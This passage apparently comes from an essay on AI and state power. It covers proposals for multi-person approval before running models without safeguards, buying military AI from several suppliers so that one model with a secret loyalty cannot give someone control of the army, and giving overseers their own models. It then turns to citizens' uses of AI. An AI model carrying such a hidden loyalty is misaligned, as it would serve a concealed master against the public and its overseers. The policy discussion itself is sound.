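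A request to use a powerful model without its safeguards would need approval from several people and leave a record that others could read. This would partly restore the old dependence on other people's cooperation, but the people who could refuse would be engineers approving changes to the model instead of soldiers receiving orders. Those engineers could still be bribed or bullied, as officers can, so it matters that some of them answer to a different institution.

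The three authors also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one model wouldn't give someone control of the whole army. They also want governments to share advanced capabilities with legislatures, courts and other overseers. A legislature with its own model could check whether the logs it received from a police system were consistent. A ruler can quickly cancel an audit, but would find it harder to take back models that a legislature and a supreme court already run on their own computers.

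The United States is far from such an arrangement, as the Anthropic dispute shows. The government asked for fewer restrictions than the law-following proposal might allow, and a court treated a developer's training of its model to refuse as a reason to exclude it. A better rule would let the Pentagon reject any model it finds unreliable, but require any model it buys to refuse clearly illegal orders. The supplier would then no longer make the decision, and the defence secretary would not have full control over it.

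### AI in citizens' hands

Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, censorship scholars whom Truex interviewed, point out that citizens use AI too. If the state gives each of 200 strikers a different bureaucratic problem, a union could use a model to compare the letters they received and find the common pattern in an hour. A welfare recipient could use one to check the arithmetic in a debt notice and draft an appeal. Journalists can use AI to search a leak that would once have taken months to read, and people under censorship can use it to translate foreign news or get help with software that evades the blocks.

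These uses make the state's work harder mainly where citizens can act on what they learn. An appeal can succeed only if an office is willing to reconsider the decision, and evidence of a pattern helps only if a newspaper will publish it or a court will hear it. Patel expects the contest to be unequal for a similar reason. He thinks AI multiplies the resources and authority people already have, and the government already has the police and the army.

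Citizens may also need the government's permission to use AI. China blocks ChatGPT and requires its own AI services to identify their users, so a dissident who asks one for advice may reveal himself to the government. Open-weight models help because a citizen can run one on a laptop without a company or ministry reading the conversation, although their published parameters also let a government ignore Anthropic's refusal. A citizen can use a laptop model to interpret an official refusal letter about as well as the AI agent that wrote it, even though a laptop can't screen 10 million people.
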